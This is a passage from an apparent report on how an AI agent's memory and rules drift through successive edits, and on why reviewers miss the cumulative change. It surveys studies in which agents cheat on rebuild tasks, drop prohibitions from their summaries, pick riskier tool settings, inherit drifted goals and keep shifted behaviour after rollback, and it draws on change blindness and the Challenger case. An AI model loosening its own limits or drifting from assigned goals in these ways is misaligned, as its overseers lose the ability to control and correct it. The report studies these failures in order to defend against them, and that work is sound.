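Results are more mixed for stronger models on longer tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on top of the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Part of that rise may be due to differences between models, since those that summarize their context more often supply more of the late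 summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in view. The lost text therefore can't explain why they started, and the drift in the text has no demonstrated effect on behaviour. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even have caused the loss, because an agent in the middle of cheating has little reason to restate the rule against it.

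The same researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions. If so, rewriting that drops rules will loosen the limits on the agent more often than it tightens them, because most rules in a store restrict the agent.

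None of these experiments included diff review. In an incremental diff, a deleted rule would have been easy to see as a removed line, but it would have appeared only in the diff for that edit. A diff against a fixed baseline would have kept showing the deletion until someone restored the rule or approved its removal.

### Harmless notes and wrong settings

An accurate note that is never edited can also change what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored small facts about a user's private life in an agent's memory, then gave the agent an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the stored fact was that the user liked to skim novels. When asked to merge a large product catalogue, the agent picked the "quick" validation setting instead of "comprehensive", which was the correct choice.

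The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios, three for each combination of five traits (impatience, thrift, love of simplicity, tolerance of risk and dislike of oversight) and seven professional fields. Each agent did the task with no memories, with five or six neutral ones, and with the same number that reflected the trait. The researchers then used fixed rules to measure the share of critical settings that had moved to a worse value than the agent chose without memories. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that reflected the trait.

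These are worst-case figures. A model generated the scenarios, tested them on GPT-5.2, and revised each one over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. The researchers then kept the strongest version that passed a human check for realism. Some notes shared words with the tool's settings, so the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove the overlap. After the swap, the effect shrank by only 15% on Gemini 3.1 Pro but by 59% on GPT-5.4.

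The effect remained when the researchers used three common memory systems instead of pasting notes directly into the prompt. Before the agent's behaviour changed, these systems had often removed the private context from what they stored, turning a remark about someone's leisure into a general preference.

Real tools have settings that can lead to this effect. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. With one of the tools, an agent whose user was relaxed about risk set a code project covered by US health-privacy law to "public".

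Tomas would approve "Likes to skim novels" without a second thought, and it would look no more suspicious in a comparison with the baseline. The result is also poor evidence that drift builds up slowly. When the researchers varied the share of trait-related notes from none to all, a small share already produced nearly the full effect, so one innocent-looking edit might do most of the harm at once.

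### After the old text comes back

Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026) is the study closest to this report's question. Tallam argues that self-modifying agents typically fail through "compositional drift", in which updates that each seem reasonable add up to behaviour that nobody explicitly authorised. This is nearly the same idea as cumulative drift, but it concerns the agent's behaviour rather than the contents of its memory.

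Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its parameters while in use. Each layer gets a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily people can undo a change, and o is how easily they can see one. All four run from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant (0.05) that prevents division by zero. Tallam gives memory μ = 0.70, c = 0.80, r = 0.35 and o = 0.55, so its score is 0.61. The self-description changes more often but scores 0.02 because it is easy to read and restore. Tallam chose these inputs as illustrations, so the scores reflect Tallam's judgment about the layers rather than measurements.

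The experiment tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone restores its old self-description. The original description told the agent to be careful and say what it did not know. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memories from a training phase in which users kept asking for speed and confidence. The agent, GPT-4.1-mini, then answered five difficult questions, such as whether to push a barely tested fix to a live system, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

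| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | From training phase | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | From training phase | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the decisive style by 5.0 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After the self-description was restored to its original wording, the decisive style was still 3.4 points above the control, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

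The result rests on very little data. Each condition seems to consist of five answers, because the averages are all multiples of 0.2, as five whole-number scores would give. Changing the score of a single reverted answer by one point would move the ratio by 0.04. Both models come from the same family, and one of them graded the other.

The content of the memories matters more. During the training phase, one user asked the agent to remember "that for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that still has this request in memory and answers quickly is doing what a user asked. Tallam restored one file and left the others unchanged. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the earlier period could affect its answers only through the remaining text. An agent that had the careful description and these memories from the start, with no edit in between, might also have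 scored 5.4, but the experiment did not test this.

On this reading, the finding supports comparing the whole store with the baseline. An incremental diff of the rollback would show the self-description returning to its approved wording, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the problem was over. A baseline diff of the entire store would still list the requests for speed.

The May 2026 version adds a second experiment, on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and 240 answers. Tallam used no judge model, and measured how far each answer was from the control answer in wording and, using embeddings, in meaning. He then divided the distance after restoration by the distance before it. For meaning, the ratio was 0.78 with one model and 0.80 with the other. But this time the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the edit or the tasks. With GPT-4o-mini,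 the restored agent's answers were 0.149 from the control, compared with 0.153 for an agent with the edited description and no memories. Adding almost any text might shift answers by that much. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lingering effect of the edit from this ordinary sensitivity, and plans a study of 2,700 answers in which some agents have their memory cleared and others get neutral filler.

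Neither experiment tests compositional drift, because the self-description changed from careful to decisive in one jump, and any reviewer who saw that diff would have noticed. Tallam advises comparing agents periodically with a baseline of their earlier behaviour instead of relying on reviews of isolated edits. That advice may well be right, but it comes from the argument rather than the data.

### Goals that an agent picks up from its history

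A change in style or in a tool setting isn't yet a change of goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested goals more directly with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions tell it to maximise profit, and letters from stakeholders press it to cut emissions. It can't do both. The researchers score drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

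A fund that invests entirely according to its instructions scores 0, one that does the opposite scores 1, and one with an 80:20 split scores 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure, while the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

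A transcript differs from an edited memory store, but both are records of earlier conduct that an agent reads before it acts. The experiment suggests that an agent can resist an argument for changing its goal and still adopt the change after reading it in its own files. A reviewer who looks for persuasive or suspicious instructions in memory would miss this, because the harmful part is a plain account of what the agent did last time.

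In a related test, the researchers replaced the instructions after 15 steps with the opposite goal and left the history in place. Whether the old goal persisted seems to depend heavily on the model. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing it, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched to the new one. Here too, correcting the instructions but not the history did not always correct the behaviour. The result rests on ten runs per model.

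It is still hard to tell whether an agent's goal has changed or only its behaviour. In the most demanding version, agents took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had kept in environmental stocks when it should have returned to maximising profit. Most invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions covered the entire budget. The agents could also have had the right goal but not finished correcting the portfolio.

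The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but were under pressure from messages and deaths in the queue to put the sickest first. After taking over a queue that had already drifted, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio and that models may favour some values over others. Drift in this test also meant treating the sickest patients first, which many people would consider an improvement. Each model had only five runs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

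### Drift that levels off

In the calculations for Tomas's limit, drift grows for as long as edits continue. In conversations, however, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift fluctuated around a level that differed between models, and did not keep growing. They measured drift as the distance between a model's predictions for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. In one test, models had to write in a formal tone with exactly three bullet points while the user kept asking for something chattier. In another, they played customers who had a fixed aim when dealing with a shop or an airline.

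To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink, and the distance settles at D* = −a/b, where the change is zero. For the smallest Llama model, D* was 20.4. When the researchers restated the user's goal at two points in the conversation, D* fell to 17.6.

This is weak evidence about long-lived agents. The conversations ran for about ten turns, the models were small by current standards (7 to 70 billion parameters), and none of them kept a memory store. The fitted line also tends to make drift look self-correcting, because a turn that measures high by chance is usually followed by a lower one even if nothing corrects the model. Drift can also level off far from where the model should be.

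Still, if the drift levelled off, incremental review would miss only a bounded amount. Suppose every edit adds $500 to Tomas's limit, but the agent also rereads the original rule and takes back a tenth of the gap between the current limit and $5,000. The gap stops growing when a tenth of it equals $500, so the limit levels off at $10,000, however many edits follow. If Tomas could live with $10,000, he would hardly need a baseline diff. If he wanted to know about any rise above 50%, he would still need one, and it would alert him at the seventh edit.

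That pull exists only if the agent can still see the original. The earlier turns stayed in view in the conversations, but an agent can't see old rules that its memory store has overwritten. Salle and colleagues describe this problem with compaction, where each summary builds on the one before and nothing restates a rule once it is lost. Chen kept the rules outside the summary and reinserted them word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens (word fragments) and brought violations back to zero in the main tests.

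### Nobody approved these edits

None of these studies follows a real memory store over months while a person approves its edits. The longest sequences are a few dozen compactions within a single task and about fifty steps in a simulation. Language models were the only reviewers that accepted or rejected individual notes. The 44 coding sessions involved real users, but they show what one summary lost, not how a store developed. Illingworth's memory file was in real use for months, but the problem there came from a line that never changed.

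The studies therefore give no value for m, the average drift per edit, which the earlier calculations depend on. The missing prohibitions in summaries are a reason to expect m to be above zero when a model rewrites its own notes unsupervised. A person who reads each edit might catch enough of the loosening to bring m back down, or might miss nearly all of it.

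## Change blindness and slow change

Psychologists have studied how well people notice changes made in small steps, mostly using pictures rather than text. Their experiments are relevant to the argument for the baseline diff, which assumes, among other things, that reviewers do not add up the steps.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in plain view. In *Change Detection*, a review of the field, Rensink (2002) points out that people miss changes even when the changes are large, repeated and expected. Most people also believe they would spot any big change in front of them, a mistake researchers call "change blindness blindness".

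### Interrupted changes and slow changes

In the classic form of change blindness, something interrupts the view at the moment of the change. A common method alternates a photograph with an altered copy, showing each for about a quarter of a second with a very short blank screen in between, until the observer finds the difference. This can take many cycles, and in some conditions hundreds. The blank makes the whole picture flicker, which masks the local flicker that would otherwise draw the eye to the change.

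In one variant, the photograph stays visible, but a few shapes flash up away from the change at the moment it happens. People still miss many changes because the shapes draw their attention.

In slow change blindness, nothing interrupts the view, but the change is so gradual that the signal at the changing spot is too weak to attract attention. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, used photographs that dissolved over 12 seconds into a version with one object added or removed. Eleven observers searched for the change, then clicked where they thought it had happened, and found 64% of the changes. Another thirteen saw the two versions as still pictures with a quarter-second blank between them and found 57%, which is not a reliable difference with groups this small. A separate group found 97% when one picture replaced the other instantly,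 without a blank.

These observers missed about a third of the slow changes. They may have noticed some of the others because a half-faded chimney looks odd in itself. In a second experiment, an object changed colour instead, so nothing looked half-faded, and observers found fewer of the gradual changes than of those interrupted by a blank.

Faces avoid the same problem, since every stage between a neutral expression and an emotional one looks natural. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) showed photographs of three people in which one person's expression, or the colour of an object, changed over 12 seconds. The 20 observers in this condition knew to look for a gradual change and had seen an example. Only 15% saw the change within a single trial. Detection was about three times as high when a blank separated two still pictures,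 and observers caught more than 80% of sudden changes. They tended to do a little better on later trials, though that could be chance.

### A change and a difference

Rensink distinguishes three abilities that are easy to confuse. People can see a change in progress, as when a light turns green. They can realise that something has changed since they last looked, by comparing what they see with what they remember. They can also notice a difference between two things by comparing them, without having seen one turn into the other. Finding the difference between two pictures side by side is therefore a different task from detecting a change between pictures shown one after the other.

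This distinction matters for memory review. Someone who reads an agent's memory store without an earlier version to compare it with has to rely on recollection to realise that a rule has changed. Change blindness seems most likely to have a counterpart in this situation. A diff shows both versions, so the reviewer only has to notice the difference between them, and an incremental diff does this as well as a baseline diff.

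Tomas, the finance manager with the growing spending limit, doesn't need to remember last month's figure when he reads an incremental diff, because the diff shows it. But the diff doesn't show the $5,000 he started from, so he has to rely on memory for that, as he would without a diff.

### One degree at a time

The experiment closest to his situation is in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 2004). Observers looked at a natural scene whose viewpoint rotated by one degree from each display to the next, with a short blank screen in between. They had to press a button when they noticed a change.

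Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010), who later adapted the method, report in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes* that half of the observers noticed no change until the scene had turned by 48 degrees. Hollingworth and Henderson report that observers often took a quite different viewpoint for an unchanged continuation of the first.

In the last of the three experiments, the rotation continued to 20 or 30 degrees. People who had still not noticed anything were then shown the first view again in a single step. A blank covered this step too, so they could not see the view jump. They now reliably detected a change.

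The observers noticed when the first view came back because their memory had changed along with the scene. If they had still remembered the first view and just never checked it against the screen, it would have matched their memory when it came back, and nothing would have seemed wrong. Hollingworth and Henderson conclude that people update their visual memory to the new state of the world even when they have not detected the change.

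This experiment includes both comparisons that matter for agent memory. Observers saw a series of separate views, each almost identical to the one before. Going from one view to the next is like reading an incremental diff, and returning to the first view is like reading a diff between the current state and the original baseline. The same people missed the change as it happened gradually but noticed it when the first view returned. Simons and colleagues compared gradual with interrupted changes but did not test whether people who had missed a gradual change would notice when the original came back.

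The total size of the turn also can't explain the failure, because the observers saw a turn of 20 or 30 degrees when it happened all at once. They missed the gradual turn because it came in steps of one degree.

### What people remember of a slow change

In *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions*, Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues (2007) tested whether people's memory of a slowly changing face retains anything of how it first looked. They asked 49 students to memorise faces without telling them that some would change. Afterwards the students chose the face they had seen from five versions, ranging from neutral to fully emotional. Thirty-five students noticed no change in any of the faces, yet they were less confident about the changing faces than about the still ones. Their choices for the changing faces were not random, but they didn't simply pick the last version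 either. They seem to have remembered a mix of earlier and later stages.

A study by Berberian and colleagues suggests that people can even adjust their behaviour to a change they haven't noticed. Students saw a pattern of twelve dots for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory, sixteen times in a row. One group of 15 was told that the pattern would stay the same, but it turned by two degrees each time, so the last pattern was rotated 30 degrees from the first. Awareness of the change and adaptation to it did not always occur together.

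In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how long such memories last. Observers watched a 20-second video online in which a large central area slowly changed colour over 16 seconds. Three quick, easy changes elsewhere showed them that the scene was not static. Immediately after the video, a cover hid the coloured area, then a comparison picture showed the area in its first colour, its last colour or, in later experiments, another colour. The observers had to say whether the picture matched what they had seen just before the cover.

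A plain grey cover disturbs visual memory very little, so observers could still draw on a fresh, detailed impression of the picture, whereas a busy cartoon overwrites that impression and leaves only what has settled into longer-lasting memory. Frey and colleagues found signs of two memories in people who had missed the change. One was precise but short-lived and held the recent state of the picture. The other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change.

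This differs from one common explanation of classic change blindness, in which people store both the old and the new picture but fail to compare them. Frey and colleagues doubt that this failure can explain the slow form. Even an observer who tried to compare would have nothing suitable to compare with, because the detailed memory no longer holds the beginning and the lasting one holds too little detail. Their account also fits the return to the first view in the rotation experiment. Observers could have noticed that change by comparing the view with their fresh impression of the rotated scene, without any memory of the original.

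Another proposed cause is serial dependence, the tendency to see a thing as more like what one saw a moment ago than it really is. In 2022 Mauro Manassi and David Whitney suggested that this bias, which they traced back as far as 15 seconds, makes a slowly changing object look stable.

Serial dependence alone probably can't explain why an observer misses a turn of 48 degrees. In an invented example, each perceived view is a blend of 80% the previous perceived view and 20% the view now on the screen. If the scene turns one degree per step, the perceived view soon trails the real one by four degrees and then turns at the same rate. After 48 steps, the observer has perceived a turn of about 44 degrees. Serial dependence can smooth and delay a change, but an observer who doesn't notice those 44 degrees must also have lost track of where the scene began.

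### A reviewer sees every edit

The obvious objection to applying these findings to memory review is that a diff tool marks each edit in colour. Tomas reads the change from $14,266 to $15,692, thinks about it and approves it. Hollingworth and Henderson's observers had no such markings. If every display had carried the label "this view is turned one degree from the last", an attentive observer could have added up the 48 degrees of rotation without looking at the scene.

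The objection is right about the edits themselves. *Failures of retrieval and comparison constrain change detection in natural scenes* (Hollingworth, 2003) found that people detected changes more reliably when a cue showed them which object to check, because they could then limit the comparison to that object. A diff's coloured lines are a stronger cue of this kind because they also show the old wording. Change blindness therefore doesn't explain why reviewers overlook memory edits, at least when they actually read the diff.

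A reviewer may lose track of how each edit relates to the starting point, so a weaker form of the analogy still holds. Without a record of the total change, reviewers have to rely on their own memory, which the experiments give some reason to distrust. After a year, Tomas probably remembers that the agent has a spending limit and that it was moderate. This resembles the lasting but coarse memory that Frey and colleagues describe, and it would fit $5,000 and $9,000 about equally well.

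The resemblance is only suggestive, because none of these experiments tested memory for written rules. A figure or a sentence is easier to repeat and write down than the exact angle of a scene, and someone who once argued with a colleague over the $5,000 may remember it for years. But the observers had to remember the first view for only seconds or minutes, while a reviewer may see hundreds of other edits between the first and twelfth versions of a rule.

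David and colleagues' result also suggests that telling reviewers to watch for drift may not be enough. Their observers had nothing to do but watch for a gradual change, and they still mostly missed it. A reviewer given this instruction but no copy of the baseline would know what to look for but have nothing to compare the current text with. It is unknown whether the instruction would help more with text than it did with faces.

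The 15% and the 48 degrees don't predict how many reviewers will miss a loosened rule, or after how many edits. The visual explanation for slow change blindness doesn't apply either, because it depends on a signal too weak to attract the eye, and each edit in a review queue arrives as a separate event that requires a decision. Serial dependence works over seconds, so it can't affect edits that are weeks apart. Approving "$14,266" last month may have shifted Tomas's standard so that he finds "$15,692" more acceptable, but it doesn't make the two figures look alike to him.

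Text also differs from pictures in that readers seem to follow meaning more closely than appearance. George McConkie and David Zola showed in 1979 that people mostly fail to notice when letters switch between upper and lower case during an eye movement, and keep reading undisturbed. A reviewer who reads for meaning should therefore have a fair chance of catching a deleted "not".

The rotation experiment is quite a good model for the drift in Tomas's limit, because each rise, like each degree of rotation, was small in itself. It is a poor model for the two sentences about renewals and routine purchases, because their effect came almost all at once.

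### Going back to the first view

If somebody put Tomas's limit back from $15,692 to $5,000 in a single edit, the incremental diff would show a 68% cut. He would certainly notice it, even though none of the twelve rises had troubled him. Almost the same thing happened in the last rotation experiment. The return to the first view was another step in the series, and it stood out because it was 20 or 30 times as large as the others.

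The finding supports the baseline diff because that diff shows the total change in one step. It suggests that people who have let many small changes pass can still see their sum. Observers whose memory had followed the scene through 30 degrees noticed the difference when they saw the first view again, without any hint that something was wrong. They could have become so used to slight differences that they missed this one too.

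They only had to detect a change, and they could do so without recognising the first view as one they had seen before. A person in their position might reasonably think that something had just moved the scene, and take the rotated view for the proper one. Tomas could make the same mistake with a baseline diff if he had worked with the higher limit for a year and the diff didn't show which version somebody had approved, and when. His impression would also depend on which version he started from, since the same two figures are a rise of 214% from the baseline and a cut of 68% from the current memory.

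The return was also unusually easy to pick out, because the whole scene turned at once and the observers had no other changes to sort through. A baseline diff after a year of edits may contain one loosened rule among many new phone numbers and delivery times, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would find it there. It also doesn't show how small a total change people would still notice, since the returns were all 20 or 30 degrees. This second limit matters less for text, because a diff marks a one-dollar change as clearly as a ten-thousand-dollar one.

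The biggest difference between the experiments and edit review is the task. The observers pressed a button if they saw something change. They never had to decide whether the new view was acceptable, and nobody gave them a reason for each degree of rotation. Tomas saw all twelve rises and had a reason for each. If he made a mistake, it was in judging the edits, and experiments on noticing can't measure that.

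## Shifting baselines and the normalization of deviance

Tomas read every rise in the spending limit and found each one reasonable, but that judgment depended on the standard he was using. Ecologists and sociologists have each described a way such a standard can shift. The two ideas differ in what the person still knows about the original standard, though people often confuse them.

A baseline shifts when people come to remember a later state as the starting point. They then measure change from there and leave out whatever changed before it. Normalization of deviance happens when people depart from a rule, see no harm come of it, and begin to treat such departures as acceptable, even though they may still remember the rule.

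In the first case, Tomas believes the limit has always been around $10,000. In the second, he knows he once approved $5,000 but thinks a year without trouble shows that figure was too cautious. A baseline diff shows him the earlier $5,000 limit, which is new information only in the first case.

### Losing the starting point

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as natural and measures later losses from there, so the baseline falls as stocks shrink. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, where the species later almost disappeared.

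ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2011) calls shifting baselines a mantra of marine science but notes that few researchers had tested the idea. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of it. In generational amnesia, people judge what is normal by their own experience, and older people's knowledge doesn't reach them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change update their idea of what is normal and forget that things were ever different.

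Papworth and colleagues also say that researchers can claim either form only if the environment has changed and the changes people perceive fit the biological records. Otherwise, a disagreement between young and old might just be nostalgia. The team found signs of both forms in a survey about birds in a Yorkshire village.

Later results are mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reports evidence of the syndrome from large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), this was mainly generational amnesia. Only a few participants knew present bird numbers well but remembered no change. Older people tended to know more about the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit, and to be more willing to support their conservation.

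*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a conservation management study, found that experience did not significantly affect people's views of the current, maximum or target numbers of any species. Its analysis suggested that any effect revealed by a larger sample would be too small to matter much in practice. People who manage conservation sites may have counts to consult, which could explain why they differ from the general public, but that is a guess.

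For agent memory, generational amnesia corresponds to a change of reviewer. Suppose Tomas leaves after the eighth edit, when the limit is $10,718, and Leila takes over without knowing that it started at $5,000. She approves the last four rises, and the limit reaches $15,692. That is 46% more than on her first day, so even a 50% cap measured from that day would not have stopped her. Measured from the $5,000 baseline, the rise is 214%.

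Personal amnesia would occur when a reviewer who stays in the role forgets what the memory used to say. The bird questionnaires suggest that this is rarer than generational amnesia, so the risk would be greater when a new reviewer takes over. But in the scene-rotation experiment, people's memory followed a change within minutes. Garden birds and rotating scenes are not much like a written rule, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

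A saved baseline would help in both cases. Leila in particular would have reason to read the baseline diff on her first day, before she starts to see $10,718 as normal.

### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Each ring was 0.28 inches thick, and the design did not allow for any erosion by hot gas.

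Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had found damage after several earlier flights. These were the most important cases.

| Flight | Damage | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Engineers traced it to holes in the protective putty, and the next flight showed no erosion |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints by about 0.04 inches | A calculation put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
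| 41-D, August 1984 | Soot got past a primary ring for the first time | Engineers judged the amount too small to matter |
| 51-C, January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed two primary rings and heat had reached a secondary one | Thiokol's review called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas also eroded the secondary ring | Engineers decided that the leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and raised the test pressure |

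The engineers became willing to accept a wider range of damage, from erosion, to soot behind the primary ring, to heat on the backup ring. The damage itself did not get steadily worse, and many flights had none.

In each case Vaughan describes, the engineers found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The accepted damage then joined the "experience base" against which they judged the next case, much as an incremental diff compares each edit with the version before it.

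Popular accounts often describe the idea as a decline in discipline. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes organizations that get away with ignoring safety protocols, and *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) describes rules that come to seem like suggestions. Vaughan's claim is more uncomfortable, because she found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, just as Tomas followed his company's procedure.

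The O-rings are a poor example of a shifting baseline. The engineers knew that the original design allowed no erosion, so they would have learned nothing new from a baseline diff showing a change from "none" to "0.171 inches". NASA also had a rough equivalent of an alarm on that diff. In July 1985 the manager of the booster project imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

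A company could treat a cap on the baseline diff in the same way. If the finance director waives the cap each month because last month's waiver caused no trouble, it no longer limits the diff.

### Was the deviance normal to everyone?

Critics of Vaughan's account mainly object that it excuses the people in charge. At least one engineer at Thiokol, Roger Boisjoly, had not come to see the seal damage as normal. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that the problem could cost lives. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on flight 51-C. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

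Vaughan, who covers these events in detail, argues that NASA's culture required numerical evidence, and that the engineers strongly suspected cold weather was a danger but lacked the data to prove it. I don't think this fully answers the criticism, since the managers could have asked for proof that the launch was safe. But both views can be partly right, because past flights may have sincerely reassured some people while others were silenced.

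Which view is right matters for memory review. If reviewers sincerely come to believe that a looser rule is safe, someone who took no part in the earlier approvals may judge it differently. If a manager overrules a reviewer who objects, there is already a second opinion, and the problem is who has the authority to decide.

Another limitation is that Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards. Organizations accept small departures from their rules all the time, usually without harm, and sometimes the original rule was too strict. One case, however thoroughly studied, can't show how often normalization leads to harm, or how to recognize the harmful kind in advance.

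### "It worked last time"

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. In the passages that Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for security and relax or drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'"

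Rehberger writes about trust in what models produce and do, not about how people review changes to an agent's memory, and he offers an observation about the industry rather than a measurement. But the same reasoning could easily appear in a memory edit. An agent that proposes raising the limit to $15,692 might add that it has placed forty orders above the old limit without a problem.

That is some evidence, but less than it sounds. If 7% of such orders were bad, a run of forty good ones would still happen about one time in twenty. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. With a constant 12% risk of losing the crew on each flight, such a run would also happen about one time in twenty. A clean record is also little evidence about conditions it doesn't include, such as a launch in freezing weather or an order twice as large as any before.

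### An experiment that its co-author no longer trusts

Vaughan's evidence is historical. An experiment can test whether people approve more when things get worse gradually, and the best-known one, in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), seemed to show that they do. Participants were given a role much like an auditor's.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Every jar held about $10. Half of the participants saw estimates that were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14.

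In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same estimates, but participants approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved. Each approval had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore earned 56 cents, slightly more than the expected fine of 50 cents.

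One detail doesn't fit the explanation very well. In the group with the gradual rise, approval went from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate barely changed, from $14.02 to $14.01.

The second study tested whether participants had changed their minds about the jars. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting estimates, 74 people estimated the next four jars themselves and earned money for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. If these numbers were sound, they would help to separate shifting baselines from the normalization of deviance. The participants' own sense of a normal jar would have shifted by about a dollar, but many had approved $14, so most of the gap would come from people approving figures they did not believe.

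But it probably isn't safe to draw any conclusion from the numbers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

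After the failed replication, nobody should cite the 52% and 24% as evidence that gradual change affects approvals, although the failure doesn't show that it has no effect.

Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, also studied slippery slopes in accounting, and found that auditors did not react to one when they assessed the risk of fraud. In this study, "slippery slope" meant that an executive first broke a minor rule and then faced a decision about misreporting profits. The finding does not directly contradict the jar studies, because the auditors did not watch a figure get slowly worse.

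Still, the part of the study about executives shows that a small breach doesn't always make people more willing to commit a larger one. Rose and colleagues tested 65 financial controllers and 69 students on executive business courses. When the finance chief was kind and relaxed about profit targets, people who had broken the minor rule were no more likely to misreport profits than people who hadn't. When the finance chief was unkind and aggressive, those who had broken the rule were less likely to misreport.

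### When standards get stricter

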